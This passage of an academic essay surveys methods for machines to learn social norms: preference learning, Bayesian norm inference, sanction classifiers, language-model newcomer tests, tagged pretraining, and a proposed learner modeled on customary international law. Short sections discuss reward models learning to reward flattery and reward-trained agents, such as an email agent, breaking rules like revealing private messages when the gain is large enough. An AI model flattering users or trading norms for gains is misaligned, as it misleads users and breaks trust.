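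Delphi's data also cover many kinds of disapproval. Delphi calls throwing a metal ball dangerous, throwing a meatball rude, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. These answers are sensible, but Delphi also classifies every act as just positive, negative, or up to the individual. The 2025 paper defends the broad approach by citing psychologists who see no coherent line between moral rules and social conventions. Even if they are right, breaking a convention is still different from doing something unwise. Someone who mixes the wrong cleaning products at home has made a dangerous mistake but may not have wronged anyone.

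### Taste, manners and flattery

Comparisons blur these differences even more, because they reduce every reason for choosing an option to one number. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer a driver who stops to one who rolls, and 80 percent prefer a blue car to a gray one. Both preferences have log-odds of 1.39, even though only stopping is a duty.

Flattery is a more serious problem for language models. Someone who asks for an opinion on their wedding speech may prefer a response that calls it moving to one that says it is too long. If raters often choose this way, the reward model learns to score praise highly. Yet the same raters might say, if asked, that an adviser ought to be honest. Their choice shows what they enjoyed reading, and a developer would be wrong to treat it as a judgment about how advisers should behave.

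A comparison between two acts doesn't show whether either is allowed, even when the rater thinks only about right and wrong. Suppose 90 percent of people judge stealing $10 to be better than stealing $1,000, and 90 percent judge giving $1,000 to charity to be better than giving $10. In both cases, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a difference of 2.2 between the scores of the two acts, although both thefts are forbidden and both gifts are permitted. As with inferred rewards, adding a constant to every score changes no predictions, so no particular score marks where conduct becomes wrong, and more comparisons of the same kind would not locate that point. Researchers have to ask raters a different question, such as whether each act is permissible.

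### Prices and excluded reasons

Even if raters did judge only whether conduct was permitted, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that a developer who turned those judgments into rewards would still leave something out, because a reward can express "do not do this" only as a penalty for doing it. A large enough gain can outweigh that penalty.

Their example is an email agent that negotiates a deal for its owner and must not reveal the private messages it handles. If the agent treats revealing a message as one harm to weigh against the value of closing the deal, a valuable enough deal can justify revealing it. If the agent treats the rule as a norm, closing the deal is no reason to reveal anything, however valuable the deal is. Other considerations can still override the norm, so the agent may be right to pass on a message that contains a threat to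 someone's life.

This idea comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that some reasons are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. A judge who must ignore a defendant's wealth leaves it out entirely rather than giving it little weight. *Norms at a Price* (2026) makes a similar point about training: a single function can record how strongly each consideration counts, but not which ones take priority over others, or why.

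The reluctant drivers from the previous section weigh the rule against the time they save, and they rolled because that time was worth more to them (10.29) than the penalty for rolling (5). Raising the penalty to 20 would make nearly all of them stop. But even with that penalty, if they were in twice the hurry, the time saved would be worth 20.58, and they would roll about 64 percent of the time.

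Delphi's makers seem to think that hurry shouldn't count at all. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes them as saying that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light, a kind of case that Delphi handled poorly. It is less clear whether an emergency should. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi also once answered that genocide would be okay if it created jobs. Delphi classed genocide itself as wrong, but its answer changed when an irrelevant benefit was added.

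One reply to Baum and colleagues is that a reward can exclude a reason if the penalty depends on the temptation. If the penalty for rolling always equals the value of the time saved plus 5, stopping scores 5 more than rolling no matter how late the driver is, and a driver with β = 1 stops 99.3 percent of the time. A separate reward for getting an injured passenger to the hospital could still outweigh the 5. This driver behaves exactly as if hurry were an excluded reason, so the claim that rewards can express only trade-offs is too strong. It holds when designers fix the penalty without knowing how large the temptation will be.

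But to cancel the right gains, designers must already know which reasons the norm excludes, and that is a large part of what they wanted the machine to learn. Baum and colleagues discuss a simpler fix, in which the norm always outranks the task. They object that the priority should depend on the context.

Another reply is that the trained model need not weigh the training reward when it acts. Training changes a network so that it produces better-scoring behavior, and the network might do this by never considering certain options. Baum and colleagues accept that something like a constraint could emerge this way, but say that nothing in the objective selects for it. They also accept that their argument about prices doesn't apply to training on demonstrations or on documents that explain a norm, because such training assigns no penalty to violations. Many language models are trained both with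 rewards and in these other ways, so we can't tell from the argument whether they hold norms as prices, and would have to examine the models themselves.

Researchers can at least find out how the people whose judgments they collect treat a rule. They could describe a driver who rolls through a stop sign and vary the reason. With invented numbers, the share of people who find the roll acceptable might look like this:

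| What the driver gains by rolling | If people treat the rule as a price | If people exclude hurry |
|---|---|---|
| **Three seconds** | 20% | 5% |
| **One minute** | 45% | 5% |
| **Ten minutes** | 80% | 5% |
| **Faster help for an injured passenger** | 90% | 90% |

The series of comparisons can distinguish the two columns, which a single comparison between stopping and rolling could not do. Approval rises with the minutes saved in one column, while in the other it stays flat until the kind of reason changes.

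## Which learning methods infer norms directly?

Inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning usually produce a single score, in which a rule is one consideration among many. A program can instead represent a norm as a rule that either holds in a community or doesn't, separate from its description of what each person wants. It can then infer both that drivers want to roll through a stop sign and that a rule forbids it.

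Alcaraz reviews several early programs that listed a behavior as a potential norm once agents had repeated it often enough. Under that rule, carrying an umbrella would count. Other programs use what people give up, how others react, or examples already marked as good or bad, all of which are better evidence of a norm than repetition.

### Norms and desires in one network

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) describe a visitor to a cafeteria in a foreign country who sees someone carry a tray to a return station. That person may like tidiness, or there may be a norm of returning trays. A second person then leaves a tray behind, and a third loudly scolds the second. The scolding suggests a norm, even though the visitor has seen one person follow it and one break it.

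Their model is a network with one norm and two people, an actor who can follow the norm and a judge who can object if the actor doesn't. Each person's action depends on the norm and on that person's own desires. In the fullest version the norm also affects the desires, because people may come to want what a norm requires. The two people share the norm but not their desires, so the actions of both are evidence about it:

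P(norm | act, reaction) ∝ P(norm) × P(act | norm) × P(reaction | norm).

The program calculates the last two terms by averaging over what each person might want.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer is 80 percent sure a town has a norm against littering. People litter 20 percent of the time if the norm exists and 50 percent if it doesn't. Witnesses object to littering 40 percent of the time if the norm exists and 5 percent if it doesn't. Seeing someone litter lowers the observer's confidence to 62 percent. If a witness then objects, it rises to 93 percent, and if the witness stays silent, it falls to 50 percent.

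Tan and Ong tested the model on 200 Americans. In one story, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street, and Darcy, who sees this, can ask Avery to pick it up. Some participants estimated the probabilities the model needed as inputs, such as how likely Avery was to litter if the norm existed. Others judged how likely the norm was to exist after seeing what Avery and Darcy did. Tan and Ong used the first group's estimates to generate the model's predictions, then compared these with the second group's judgments. As predicted, people's belief in the norm fell when Avery littered and rose again when Darcy objected.

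The version in which norms affect both desires and actions correlated at 0.93 with people's judgments. The correlation was 0.89 when desires didn't depend on norms, and 0.83 when norms affected actions only through desires. That last version attributed the littering mostly to Avery's desire to litter, so the probability it assigned to the norm stayed too high.

A similar story about cafeteria trays gave a less clear result. The version in which norms work only through desires did best, at 0.98, while the fullest version did no better than one with no norm, both at 0.94. Many participants were also certain of the norms before either story began. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people weigh acts and reprimands roughly according to Bayes' rule, but it didn't test whether a program could discover an unfamiliar norm.

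The network allows that Darcy may just want a clean street. But it identifies a norm by its influence on everybody, and a taste that everybody shares has the same influence. An objection from someone with nothing to gain would be better evidence of a norm.

### What people give up

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes a program that learns norms by watching others in a simulated village. Oldenburg and Tan call the setting a norm-augmented Markov game. In an ordinary Markov game, several agents act in the same world, each with its own reward function. The augmented version adds a set of possible norms, each a function that takes an agent's history and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has violated the norm. For each norm, the learner starts with a probability that all the agents comply with it at least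 1 − ε of the time, where ε is the tolerated rate of violation.

The villagers eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. One norm forbids taking apples from someone else's territory. Another requires cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 percent polluted, and a third requires farmers to pay the cleaners in apples. Three experienced agents followed five such norms while a newcomer watched, with 68 candidate norms to consider. After each action, the newcomer updated its belief in each candidate:

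P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm).

To find P(action | norm), the program estimates each action's value to the other agent if that norm were in force, then applies the exponential formula from inverse reinforcement learning. As in constraint learning, when an agent gives up something it wants, such as a neighbor's apples, that is evidence of a prohibition. But this method produces a probability that the rule exists rather than a penalty.

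The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because the newcomer started with a list of candidate rules and a good model of how the village worked.

The newcomer did badly on the farmer's duty to pay. After 300 steps, its average confidence in that norm was only 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples, so the duty was hard to fulfill, and the newcomer often concluded that it did not exist. Oldenburg and Tan say that better learners should distinguish an unintended failure to comply from the absence of a norm. A farmer who chases a cleaner to hand over apples is trying to pay, and the attempt should count as evidence for the norm even if it fails. International lawyers treated Senegal's repeated promises to prosecute Habré in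 much the same way.

The newcomer also believed in many norms that nobody followed. By the end it had found 83 percent of the five real norms, but only 32 percent of the norms it had accepted were real. It concluded, for example, that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 percent dirty. The cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so the newcomer had never seen anyone move under those conditions.

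A widely broken rule fares even worse, because the definition excludes it. With ε at 5 percent, a rule that people break 99.5 percent of the time can't be a norm in this game. Raising ε would help only if the learner also had an accurate estimate of how tempting the violation was. Suppose breaking the stop sign rule costs a driver 5, and the learner estimates that rolling is worth 2. It predicts that drivers will roll 5 percent of the time if there is a norm and 88 percent if there isn't. Each roll then divides the odds of a norm by about 19, so three rolls practically rule it out. If the learner used the correct value of 10.29, as for the reluctant drivers described earlier, one full stop among 200 drivers would multiply the odds of a norm by about 55, because drivers with no norm would almost never stop.

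Oldenburg and Tan also replaced old agents with novices to see whether norms would survive. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The duties died out, and even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them. Agents sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through, which left the novices with less evidence of it. A community whose newcomers learn only from conduct can therefore lose a rule that everyone once held. Three agents who started without norms also came to agree on several, many of them useless, because each treated the others' experiments as evidence of norms.

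Researchers have tried a Bayesian method on states too. According to Alcaraz, Murali and colleagues searched for norms in sequences of events between pairs of countries from the GDELT database. A model that included norms explained the events better than one that used probabilities alone. This search resembles the lawyers' inquiry into practice. An event log may record that one government protested to another without recording whether it called the conduct unlawful.

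### Learning from punishment

Nobody punished anyone in Oldenburg and Tan's village, but the agents in an earlier paper by Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), learn mainly from punishment. An agent can zap a nearby agent with a beam that freezes it for 25 steps. If the target is zapped again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for a while. Whenever one agent is in range to zap another, the game records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. A zap counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent can access all these records.

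Each agent trains a neural network classifier on the records to predict from an image of the scene whether the group would disapprove. The agent gets a small reward for zapping when the classifier predicts disapproval, and loses twice as much for zapping when it doesn't. Agents therefore learn to punish what the group punishes, and they learn to avoid punishment because it lowers their reward.

In one game, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. A color grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone gains if the group settles on one color. But half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Over 20 runs with the classifier, the most common color took up more than half of the berry patches on average, and the agents earned more in total than agents without the classifier. They also did better over 10 runs of a second game,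 in which a group had to choose which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. They didn't zap one another less in either game, so the gains must have come from a change in whom they zapped.

Some groups settled on blue berries, which nobody preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and zap those who didn't plant, the classifier learned that pattern and the group kept to it. The method learns what a group punishes, whether or not the group benefits.

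The team also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps, because the gains faded otherwise. This may be because agents stop doing what others punish, so new examples disappear and the network forgets that the conduct was wrong. A rule that everybody obeys is therefore difficult for this method too. Alcaraz makes a similar point about programs that only observe, which struggle to find prohibitions that nobody breaks.

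Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate their definitions with drivers. A honk counts as disapproval, and every moment when a driver could honk but doesn't counts as approval, so almost every rolling stop would count as approved. International lawyers would object, since they count silence as acceptance only if the circumstances called for a reaction.

The classifier could still find the rule, because its training gives punished and unpunished events equal total weight. It therefore labels an act as disapproved if people punish it more often than the average act. Suppose the police ticket one rolling stop in 1,000 and nobody objects to full stops. The classifier would label rolling as disapproved, though only just, even if 99.5 percent of drivers roll. This is an advantage over methods that rely on conduct. But if drivers also honk at one full stop in 200, stopping draws more reactions than rolling,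 and the labels switch. The classifier would then have learned the looser rule that drivers may apply to one another, or merely that they are impatient.

### Norms as patterns of approval

Several of the same researchers later developed a general account of norms in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024). They define a convention as a pattern of behavior that people reproduce because others have done so before. For example, English speakers say "hello" when they answer the phone, but another word would work equally well. They call a behavior normative if a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative, and if that pattern extends across a society, not just a family or group of friends.

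Under this definition, conduct can be normative even if it is uncommon, as long as sanctions for departing from it are common. For example, a full stop at a stop sign is normative if people across society generally disapprove of rolling through, even if few drivers stop. The lawyers' method is stricter because it requires states to generally follow a rule as well as treat departures as breaches. The theory has trouble with a rule that people sincerely accept but never mention, because there are no sanctions to identify it by.

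Leibo and colleagues think sanctions work largely by informing third parties. If someone tells friends that the president behaved appallingly, the president may never hear of it, but the friends learn what the speaker's group expects of presidents. Sanctions in this theory are therefore pieces of language that people remember, whereas in reinforcement learning they are numerical rewards or penalties. Leibo and colleagues consider Vinitsky's classifier compatible with their view.

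The updated version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), defines a sanction as social information that makes the less likely of two acts the more likely one. Taken literally, this excludes a ticket if the driver is still more likely to roll through a stop sign than to stop afterwards. The 2024 definition seems better for studying widespread wrongdoing, because it only requires a sanction to make the sanctioned act less likely.

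### Newcomers in unfamiliar communities

Recent studies test whether language models can learn a community's norms from sanctions. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model controls a newcomer in a simulated café or shop that has a hidden norm, such as which door to leave by. The study uses 50 invented, arbitrary norms so that models can't rely on what they already know. A red X appears on any agent that breaks the norm. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, then must complete new tasks without breaking it.

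Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 percent of the tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent. When told the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7 percent, so most of its failures came from not finding the norm. Humans scored 88.0 percent, but that figure uses the best of about four people for each norm, so a typical person may do worse.

The models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of another group. It saw others make 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this belief, but changed it only after being punished itself. Those moves were strong evidence against the belief because every violation in NormGym draws an X. An unpunished roll through a real stop sign is much weaker evidence, since most rolls go unpunished whatever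 the rule is.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested more directly whether models can separate a norm from a habit. A newcomer discusses exam questions with other agents, who share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. Otherwise they reply "No response." Individual agents also have quirks that nobody enforces. The researchers tried several ways of helping the newcomer infer the norm, but it also copied more quirks with the methods that worked better. Comparing accepted messages with rejected ones reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

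The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks that took up a lot of space, such as starting with a sonnet. Wynn and colleagues cite research finding that preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models didn't become more selective. For the best model, Gemma 4 31B, accuracy on the questions and success in following the norm each fell by more than half.

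Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave all the other agents a habit that nobody punished. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms tested. The test was fairly easy, because the model had already solved these norms perfectly. The sanctions were also clearer, because a red X appeared right after the offending move. An agent that gets no response has to guess what in its message was wrong, and disapproval among people is often closer to that.

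### Stories and tagged text

A learner doesn't need to interpret reactions if someone has already marked the conduct as good or bad. *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip, has done this since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, took 1,387 sentences from the strip, replaced the characters' names with pronouns, and trained language models on half of them to tell which character's behavior each sentence described. The best model was right on 90.8 percent of the other half.

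People scored only 81.8 percent, but the comparison may be unfair. The researchers used the same procedure as for labeling other stories, telling people to consider whether the behavior would be surprising. Bad behavior is often unsurprising, so this instruction mixes what is usual with what is right.

The model did less well on *Plotto*, a 1920s book of story plots. Without further training, it agreed with people's labels on 74.1 percent of the plot points. The reported precision and recall imply that about 74 percent of the plot points shared one label, so a program that always gave that label would have scored about as well. The model had some ability to tell apart plot points with different labels, but the accuracy figure overstates how well its training transferred.

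Al Nahian and colleagues later used this classifier to guide agents in text games. In one game, a superhero can stop a bank robbery faster by beating an informant and shooting the robber. The agent learns from the reward for completing the task, and the classifier then reranks its possible actions at each step. The researchers found that this balanced the task and the norms better than adding a reward for following norms to the task reward, a method whose results depend on how the two are weighted.

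Because the strip shows Goofus and Gallant together, its sentences would have the same labels even if 99 percent of children behaved like Goofus. This makes it especially useful for learning about widespread wrongdoing. But the labels show only what the strip's writers approve of, and, like labels from human raters, they don't separate duties from good manners or common sense.

Developers can also mark the text a language model learns from. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used a reward model to score the training text. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that a program puts a "good" marker before each sentence or line that scores above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The language model learns from all of it, and developers then have it generate text following the "good" marker.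 The tests covered offensive language, personal information and code formatting. Of the five training methods Korbak and colleagues compared, this one gave the best trade-off between satisfying preferences and keeping the model capable.

Unlike ordinary preference training, tagging separates what people do from what they approve of. Suppose the text describes 1,000 drivers, 995 who make rolling stops and 5 who stop fully, and the tags are always correct. After the "good" tag, the model describes only full stops. It has also learned about the rolling stops, and developers can recover how common they are by combining what the model writes after each tag with how often each tag appears.

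However, small tagging errors matter a lot when wrongdoing is common. If the reward model wrongly marks 2 percent of the rolls as good, the examples marked "good" include about 20 rolls and only 5 stops, so the model describes a roll 80 percent of the time after the "good" marker. For the model to describe a full stop 99 percent of the time, the reward model could wrongly mark only about one roll in 20,000 as good.

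### When most people break the norm

| Method | Evidence for practice | Evidence for acceptance | Conclusion when most people break the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network of norms and desires** (Tan and Ong) | What the actor does | Whether a witness objects | Each breach lowers belief in the norm, and each objection raises it |
| **Bayesian rule learning** (Oldenburg and Tan) | Every agent's actions | Only indirect: agents give up things they want | There is probably no norm |
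| **Classifier of sanctions** (Vinitsky and colleagues) | What agents do when others could punish them | Punishment, or the lack of it | The norm exists if people punish breaches more often than other conduct |
| **Language model as newcomer** (Li and colleagues; Wynn and colleagues) | What others do | Visible penalties or refusals to respond | Untested; the models make poor use of penalties on others and may copy habits |
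| **Labeled stories** (Frazier and colleagues) | None | Which character the writers hold up as an example | The norm exists, because the labels don't depend on how common the conduct is |
| **Tagged text** (Korbak and colleagues) | How often the text describes each kind of conduct | The tags | The norm exists if the tags are almost perfectly accurate |

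## How would a learner apply the two-element method?

Most programs that directly learn norms combine what people do and how others react into one estimate. A learner modeled on international lawyers would keep two estimates, one of how common the conduct is and one of whether people consider it binding. No published system appears to apply *opinio juris* to value learning. The nearest work has other aims. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares the precedents that guide judges with the data that train AI systems. Deeks and Hollis (2025), in *Large Language Models and International Law*, had chatbots identify customary rules to help lawyers. The five-step design below is a proposal that nobody has built or tested.

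### Stating a candidate norm

The learner starts with a sentence that may or may not be true of a community. It has to specify who must, must not or may do what, under which conditions, and whose acceptance counts. One candidate is "Drivers in this town must come to a full stop at a stop sign, even on an empty road." Another is "Drivers in this town must slow right down and give way." The learner should test both, because a slow roll breaks only the first.

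Each candidate should contain only one requirement. In one of the simulated communities Wynn and colleagues studied, members enforced the use of one symbol and had three pointless habits. A model wrote a single rule that demanded all four. With four separate candidates, it could have checked each against the messages the community had refused to answer.

A language model could draft candidate norms from complaints and excuses, since these often mention the rule at issue. The wording need not be perfect, because people can share a norm while disagreeing about how to phrase it or what it is for (Mattei-Gentili, 2026, *Proving Customary Norms*). But Tasioulas (2015), in *Customary International Law*, argues that deriving a customary norm from practice and *opinio juris* usually takes some moral judgment. If so, whoever drafts the candidates makes some of these judgments, perhaps without noticing.

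### Estimating practice

Next, the learner estimates how often people comply when they could do otherwise, leaving out drivers who had to wait for crossing traffic. It also needs a varied sample. Mattei-Gentili wants courts to look at states from different regions, with different legal systems and levels of development. For a stop sign, this could mean recording several neighborhoods at different hours.

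A large number of recordings can easily outweigh all the other evidence. If each roll favored "no rule" by just 1 percent, 995 rolls would put the odds against the rule at about 20,000 to 1. But the rolls aren't independent evidence, because the drivers face the same temptation and many of them picked up the habit from one another. It makes more sense to treat the overall rate as a single observation and estimate how much more often such a low rate occurs without a rule than with one. Engineers would have to get that ratio from other norms whose status they already know.

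### Estimating acceptance

For the third step, the learner needs records of how people respond to departures. According to Mattei-Gentili, the main clues are disapproval from others and ways of acting that suggest a sense of duty. People who break a norm also tend to hide the breach or disguise it as compliance. Even coolness toward the offender can count as a sanction.

The United Nations conclusions require this inquiry to be separate from the one into practice, but scholars disagree about whether it should be. Cho (2024), in *Why Do Nations Obey Custom?*, traces the division to Descartes's separation of mind and body, and argues that dividing the elements leads to circular reasoning and disputes over which one matters more. Mattei-Gentili keeps both elements but says courts need separate reasons for each, which can come from the same materials, because we can infer what people think only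 from what they do and say.

That is a reasonable account of how judges work, but a program that reuses its evidence will count it twice. Suppose a thousand recordings favor "no rule" by 20 to 1. If the program uses them again to conclude that drivers feel no duty, the odds become 400 to 1, although nobody has observed anything new. The program should therefore count each record only once, unless engineers explicitly model how its two uses are related.

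A language model would probably have to sort the excuses and complaints, and it could make some of them up. When Deeks and Hollis tested ChatGPT, it described the two-element method correctly, recognized the ban on torture as customary law and declined to say the same of a ban on the death penalty. But it also listed Australia among the states that had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea, and could produce no evidence when asked. For the views of several African, Asian and Latin American states on responsibility for armed groups and other non-state actors, it cited a single report about equality for gay and transgender people in Africa, which contained no evidence of those views.

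Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but the learner should still count an excuse only if it comes with a record that a person can check.

### Ten ticketed drivers

An example with invented numbers shows how the estimates combine. The learner wants to know whether drivers in a town hold a full stop at stop signs to be binding, and starts with even odds. Almost everyone rolls through the signs, which favors "no rule" by 20 to 1. The police then ticket ten drivers. Nine make an excuse or deny rolling, and one claims a right to roll.

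Suppose a ticketed driver makes an excuse or a denial with probability 0.9 if the rule is binding and 0.3 if it isn't. Otherwise the driver claims a right, which has probability 0.1 if the rule is binding and 0.7 if it isn't.

| Evidence | Effect on the odds of a rule | Odds of a rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **None yet** | | 1 to 1 |
| **Almost everyone rolls** | Divides them by 20 | 1 to 20 |
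| **Nine excuses or denials** | Multiply them by 3 nine times | 984 to 1 |
| **One claim of a right** | Divides them by 7 | 141 to 1 |

The probability that drivers hold the rule binding is now 99.3 percent, even though hardly anyone follows it.

But drivers may make excuses just to avoid a fine. Suppose this fear makes excuses and denials 0.8 likely even without a binding rule. The calculation becomes

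odds of a rule = (1/20) × (0.9/0.8)⁹ × (0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.072,

which is a probability of about 7 percent. The ten drivers gave exactly the same answers in both cases. The result depends on how often people make excuses when they don't accept a rule, which the tickets alone can't show. Researchers could estimate this by looking at how people respond to fines for things that hardly anyone considers wrong. They could also listen to drivers who have nothing to fear, for example when they talk to friends about their driving.

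The calculation also assumes independence. Once we know whether the rule is binding, one driver's answer must not help us predict another's, and the answers must not depend on how common rolling is. If all nine drivers copied their excuse from the same website, the nine excuses provide about as much evidence as one. With the original numbers, the probability of a rule would then be 2 percent instead of 99.3 percent. The learner would need at least five independent excuses, alongside the one claim of a right, to find the rule more likely than not.

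### Classifying departures

Once the learner has found a rule, it can use people's responses, as lawyers do, to sort departures into breaches, accepted exceptions, mistakes and challenges to the rule. An excuse usually points to a breach, but if other people accept it, as they might from a driver with an injured passenger, the case may be an exception. If many drivers claim a right to roll through stop signs and nobody objects, the learner should reconsider whether the rule still exists.

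Mattei-Gentili similarly distinguishes the United States in the Nicaragua case, which broke a rule it accepted, from Germany in the North Sea cases, which had never accepted the rule at issue there.

Most departures get no response. If police ticket 10 of 995 drivers who roll through a stop sign, the learner has no direct evidence about the other 985. It can use what it learned from the ten to classify the rest as probable breaches, but it must not then count those labels as evidence for the rule, because every new breach would make the rule seem better supported.

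### Deciding what to do

In the last step, the machine uses the two estimates to guide its behavior. It uses the estimate of practice mostly to predict other people, and the estimate of acceptance to choose its own conduct.

| What the learner finds | What the machine does | What it expects from others |
|---|---|---|
| **Practiced and held binding**, such as waiting in line | Complies | Compliance, and complaints about anyone who pushes in |
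| **Held binding but not practiced**, such as a full stop on an empty road | Complies, unless an accepted exception applies | Frequent breaches |
| **Practiced but not held binding**, such as carrying an umbrella | Does it if it is useful | The usual conduct, but no complaints about departures |
| **Neither**, such as walking to work backwards | Does as its task requires | Little of this conduct, and no duty to avoid it |

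A car that estimates both what people do and what they hold binding can stop at the sign and still allow for the driver behind, who probably expects it to roll through. A separate problem is that a community may accept an unjust rule, so following what people hold binding can also go wrong.

The machine also needs a threshold for treating an uncertain rule as real. Mattei-Gentili suggests that courts accept a norm when it is more likely than not, provided the evidence also forms a coherent account of the practice, the departures and people's reactions. Mattei-Gentili leaves open whether the threshold should change with the stakes, but for a machine it probably should. If breaking a real rule is *k* times as bad as obeying one that doesn't exist, the machine should obey whenever

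P(rule) > 1 / (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 20, the threshold is 4.8 percent, so the car would make a full stop even if the probability of a rule were only 7 percent. That caution is reasonable when stopping takes only three seconds. But a machine with thousands of candidate norms could do almost nothing if it obeyed every norm with a 5 percent chance of being real. Low thresholds make sense for rules that prevent serious harm, and the machine could ask someone about the others.

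The formula only handles doubt about whether a rule exists. It doesn't let the machine break a rule it is sure of whenever the gain is large enough, which Baum and colleagues worried rewards would do.

### Should the learner require practice?

Unlike international law, the learner in the example recognizes a customary rule that nobody practices, because enough excuses can outweigh the rolling. Some lawyers favor a similar approach, called the sliding scale, in which strong evidence of one element makes up for weak evidence of the other. Mattei-Gentili rejects it, arguing that every customary norm consists of both a shared practice and shared expectations, so a court that finds only one of them is wrong to announce a norm.

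A strict practice requirement would keep a learner from adopting the many standards that people endorse but don't seriously apply to anyone. For example, most people would probably agree that you ought to read a contract before you sign it, yet almost nobody reads the terms of a new app, and nobody scolds a friend for skipping them. A learner that relied on what people say they ought to do would find a duty here and might insist on reading the terms aloud. The requirement would also keep the machine's behavior predictable to the people around it, who are used to what others do. Strictness also matters because if the same software runs in a million cars, all of them will follow any rule it infers by mistake.

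But a strict requirement would defeat the purpose of the design. A learner that rejected every rule followed by fewer than half of people would discard the full stop before considering any excuses, and no later evidence about acceptance could bring the rule back. It would miss widespread wrongdoing for the same reason as the definition of a norm that Olson and Forbus criticized.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. A custom that a court recognizes binds nearly every state, while a norm that the learner infers only affects how one kind of machine behaves. If the learner wrongly infers that drivers must stop, its passengers lose a few seconds.

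It would be better to require that people treat the rule as binding, even if they rarely comply. They might show this by complaining about breaches, punishing them, making excuses when nothing forces them to, or complying once the temptation disappears. The supposed duty to read an app's terms fails this test, but the full stop can pass it. The requirement is close to what lawyers do, since they count protests and legislation as practice, and Mattei-Gentili counts declarations too. How often people comply would then be evidence about the rule, as in the example, but no longer a condition for it. The main drawback is that the learner would miss a rule that people sincerely accept but never mention or enforce.

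### Why not just read the law?

For stop signs, this may seem like needless work, because a program can look up the traffic code, which requires a full stop. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) proposed using public law as an up-to-date source of values that a democracy has endorsed. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "legal alignment" for the broader approach of designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods.

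Their main argument is that law has more legitimacy than the alternatives. In a democracy, people can follow and influence how their representatives make laws, and they can vote to change them. AI companies mostly write the principles for their own systems, with little public input. Law is also more detailed, because courts have spent centuries applying general rules to particular disputes. When a legislature amends a law, the standard for the machine changes too, though engineers still have to make sure the machine follows the new version.

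Boeglin (2026) argues in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* that although a machine can't learn what is ethical by watching people in general, it might learn what is legal by watching judges, since judges decide whether other people's conduct was lawful. In 1932, for example, an American court held that it was unreasonable to run a tugboat without a radio, although most of the industry did so. In 1965, the Supreme Court found it misleading to advertise that a shaving cream could shave sandpaper, although exaggerated advertisements were common. A program that learned from these decisions wouldn't treat conduct as acceptable just because it was common.

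Boeglin also expects law to be easier to learn than ethics because lawyers agree more about what is legal than people do about what is ethical. Part of the evidence is that appeals courts uphold more than 90 percent of federal trial court decisions. That figure probably overstates the agreement, since appeals courts defer to trial judges on many questions. Still, the general point seems right, and case reports describe a huge amount of conduct that someone with authority has already labeled.

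Written law covers only some norms, however. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a lower bound, because law includes only a small part of what a community values. For example, it usually doesn't require people to wait their turn at a bakery. Boeglin suggests several ways for a machine to proceed when the law doesn't settle a question, one of which is to follow its user's ethical views. But a user in a hurry might be happy for a robot to push in. The people already in line would object, and the two-element learner would treat their objections as evidence of a norm. Customary international law isn't written in a statute either, so somebody has to use the two-element method to identify its rules before a machine can read them.

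A statute can also be evidence for the learner, since legislatures often write down rules that people already accept. Suppose the traffic code raised the starting odds in the ticket example from even to 10 to 1 (also an invented number). The probability that drivers hold the rule binding would then be 42 percent instead of 7 percent, even after accounting for the fear of fines. This is still only an estimate of what drivers accept, and the legal duty to stop exists whatever the learner concludes.

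### Statutes that nobody enforces

The United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, and Boeglin thinks no one can obey them all. Kolt and colleagues add that legislators write most laws expecting only partial enforcement. A car that obeyed every traffic law might disrupt practices that the public and lawmakers quietly endorse, such as speeding to a hospital in an emergency.

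Boeglin suggests that AI systems could concentrate on avoiding serious risks of breaking laws that carry meaningful penalties and that officials regularly enforce. This makes sense for a company that wants to limit its liability, but it is a poor way to decide which rules matter. Officials may leave a law unenforced because nobody cares about it anymore, or because they are overworked, afraid or breaking it themselves. In a country where nobody prosecutes officials for taking bribes, an AI system that followed this advice might treat the ban on bribery as optional.

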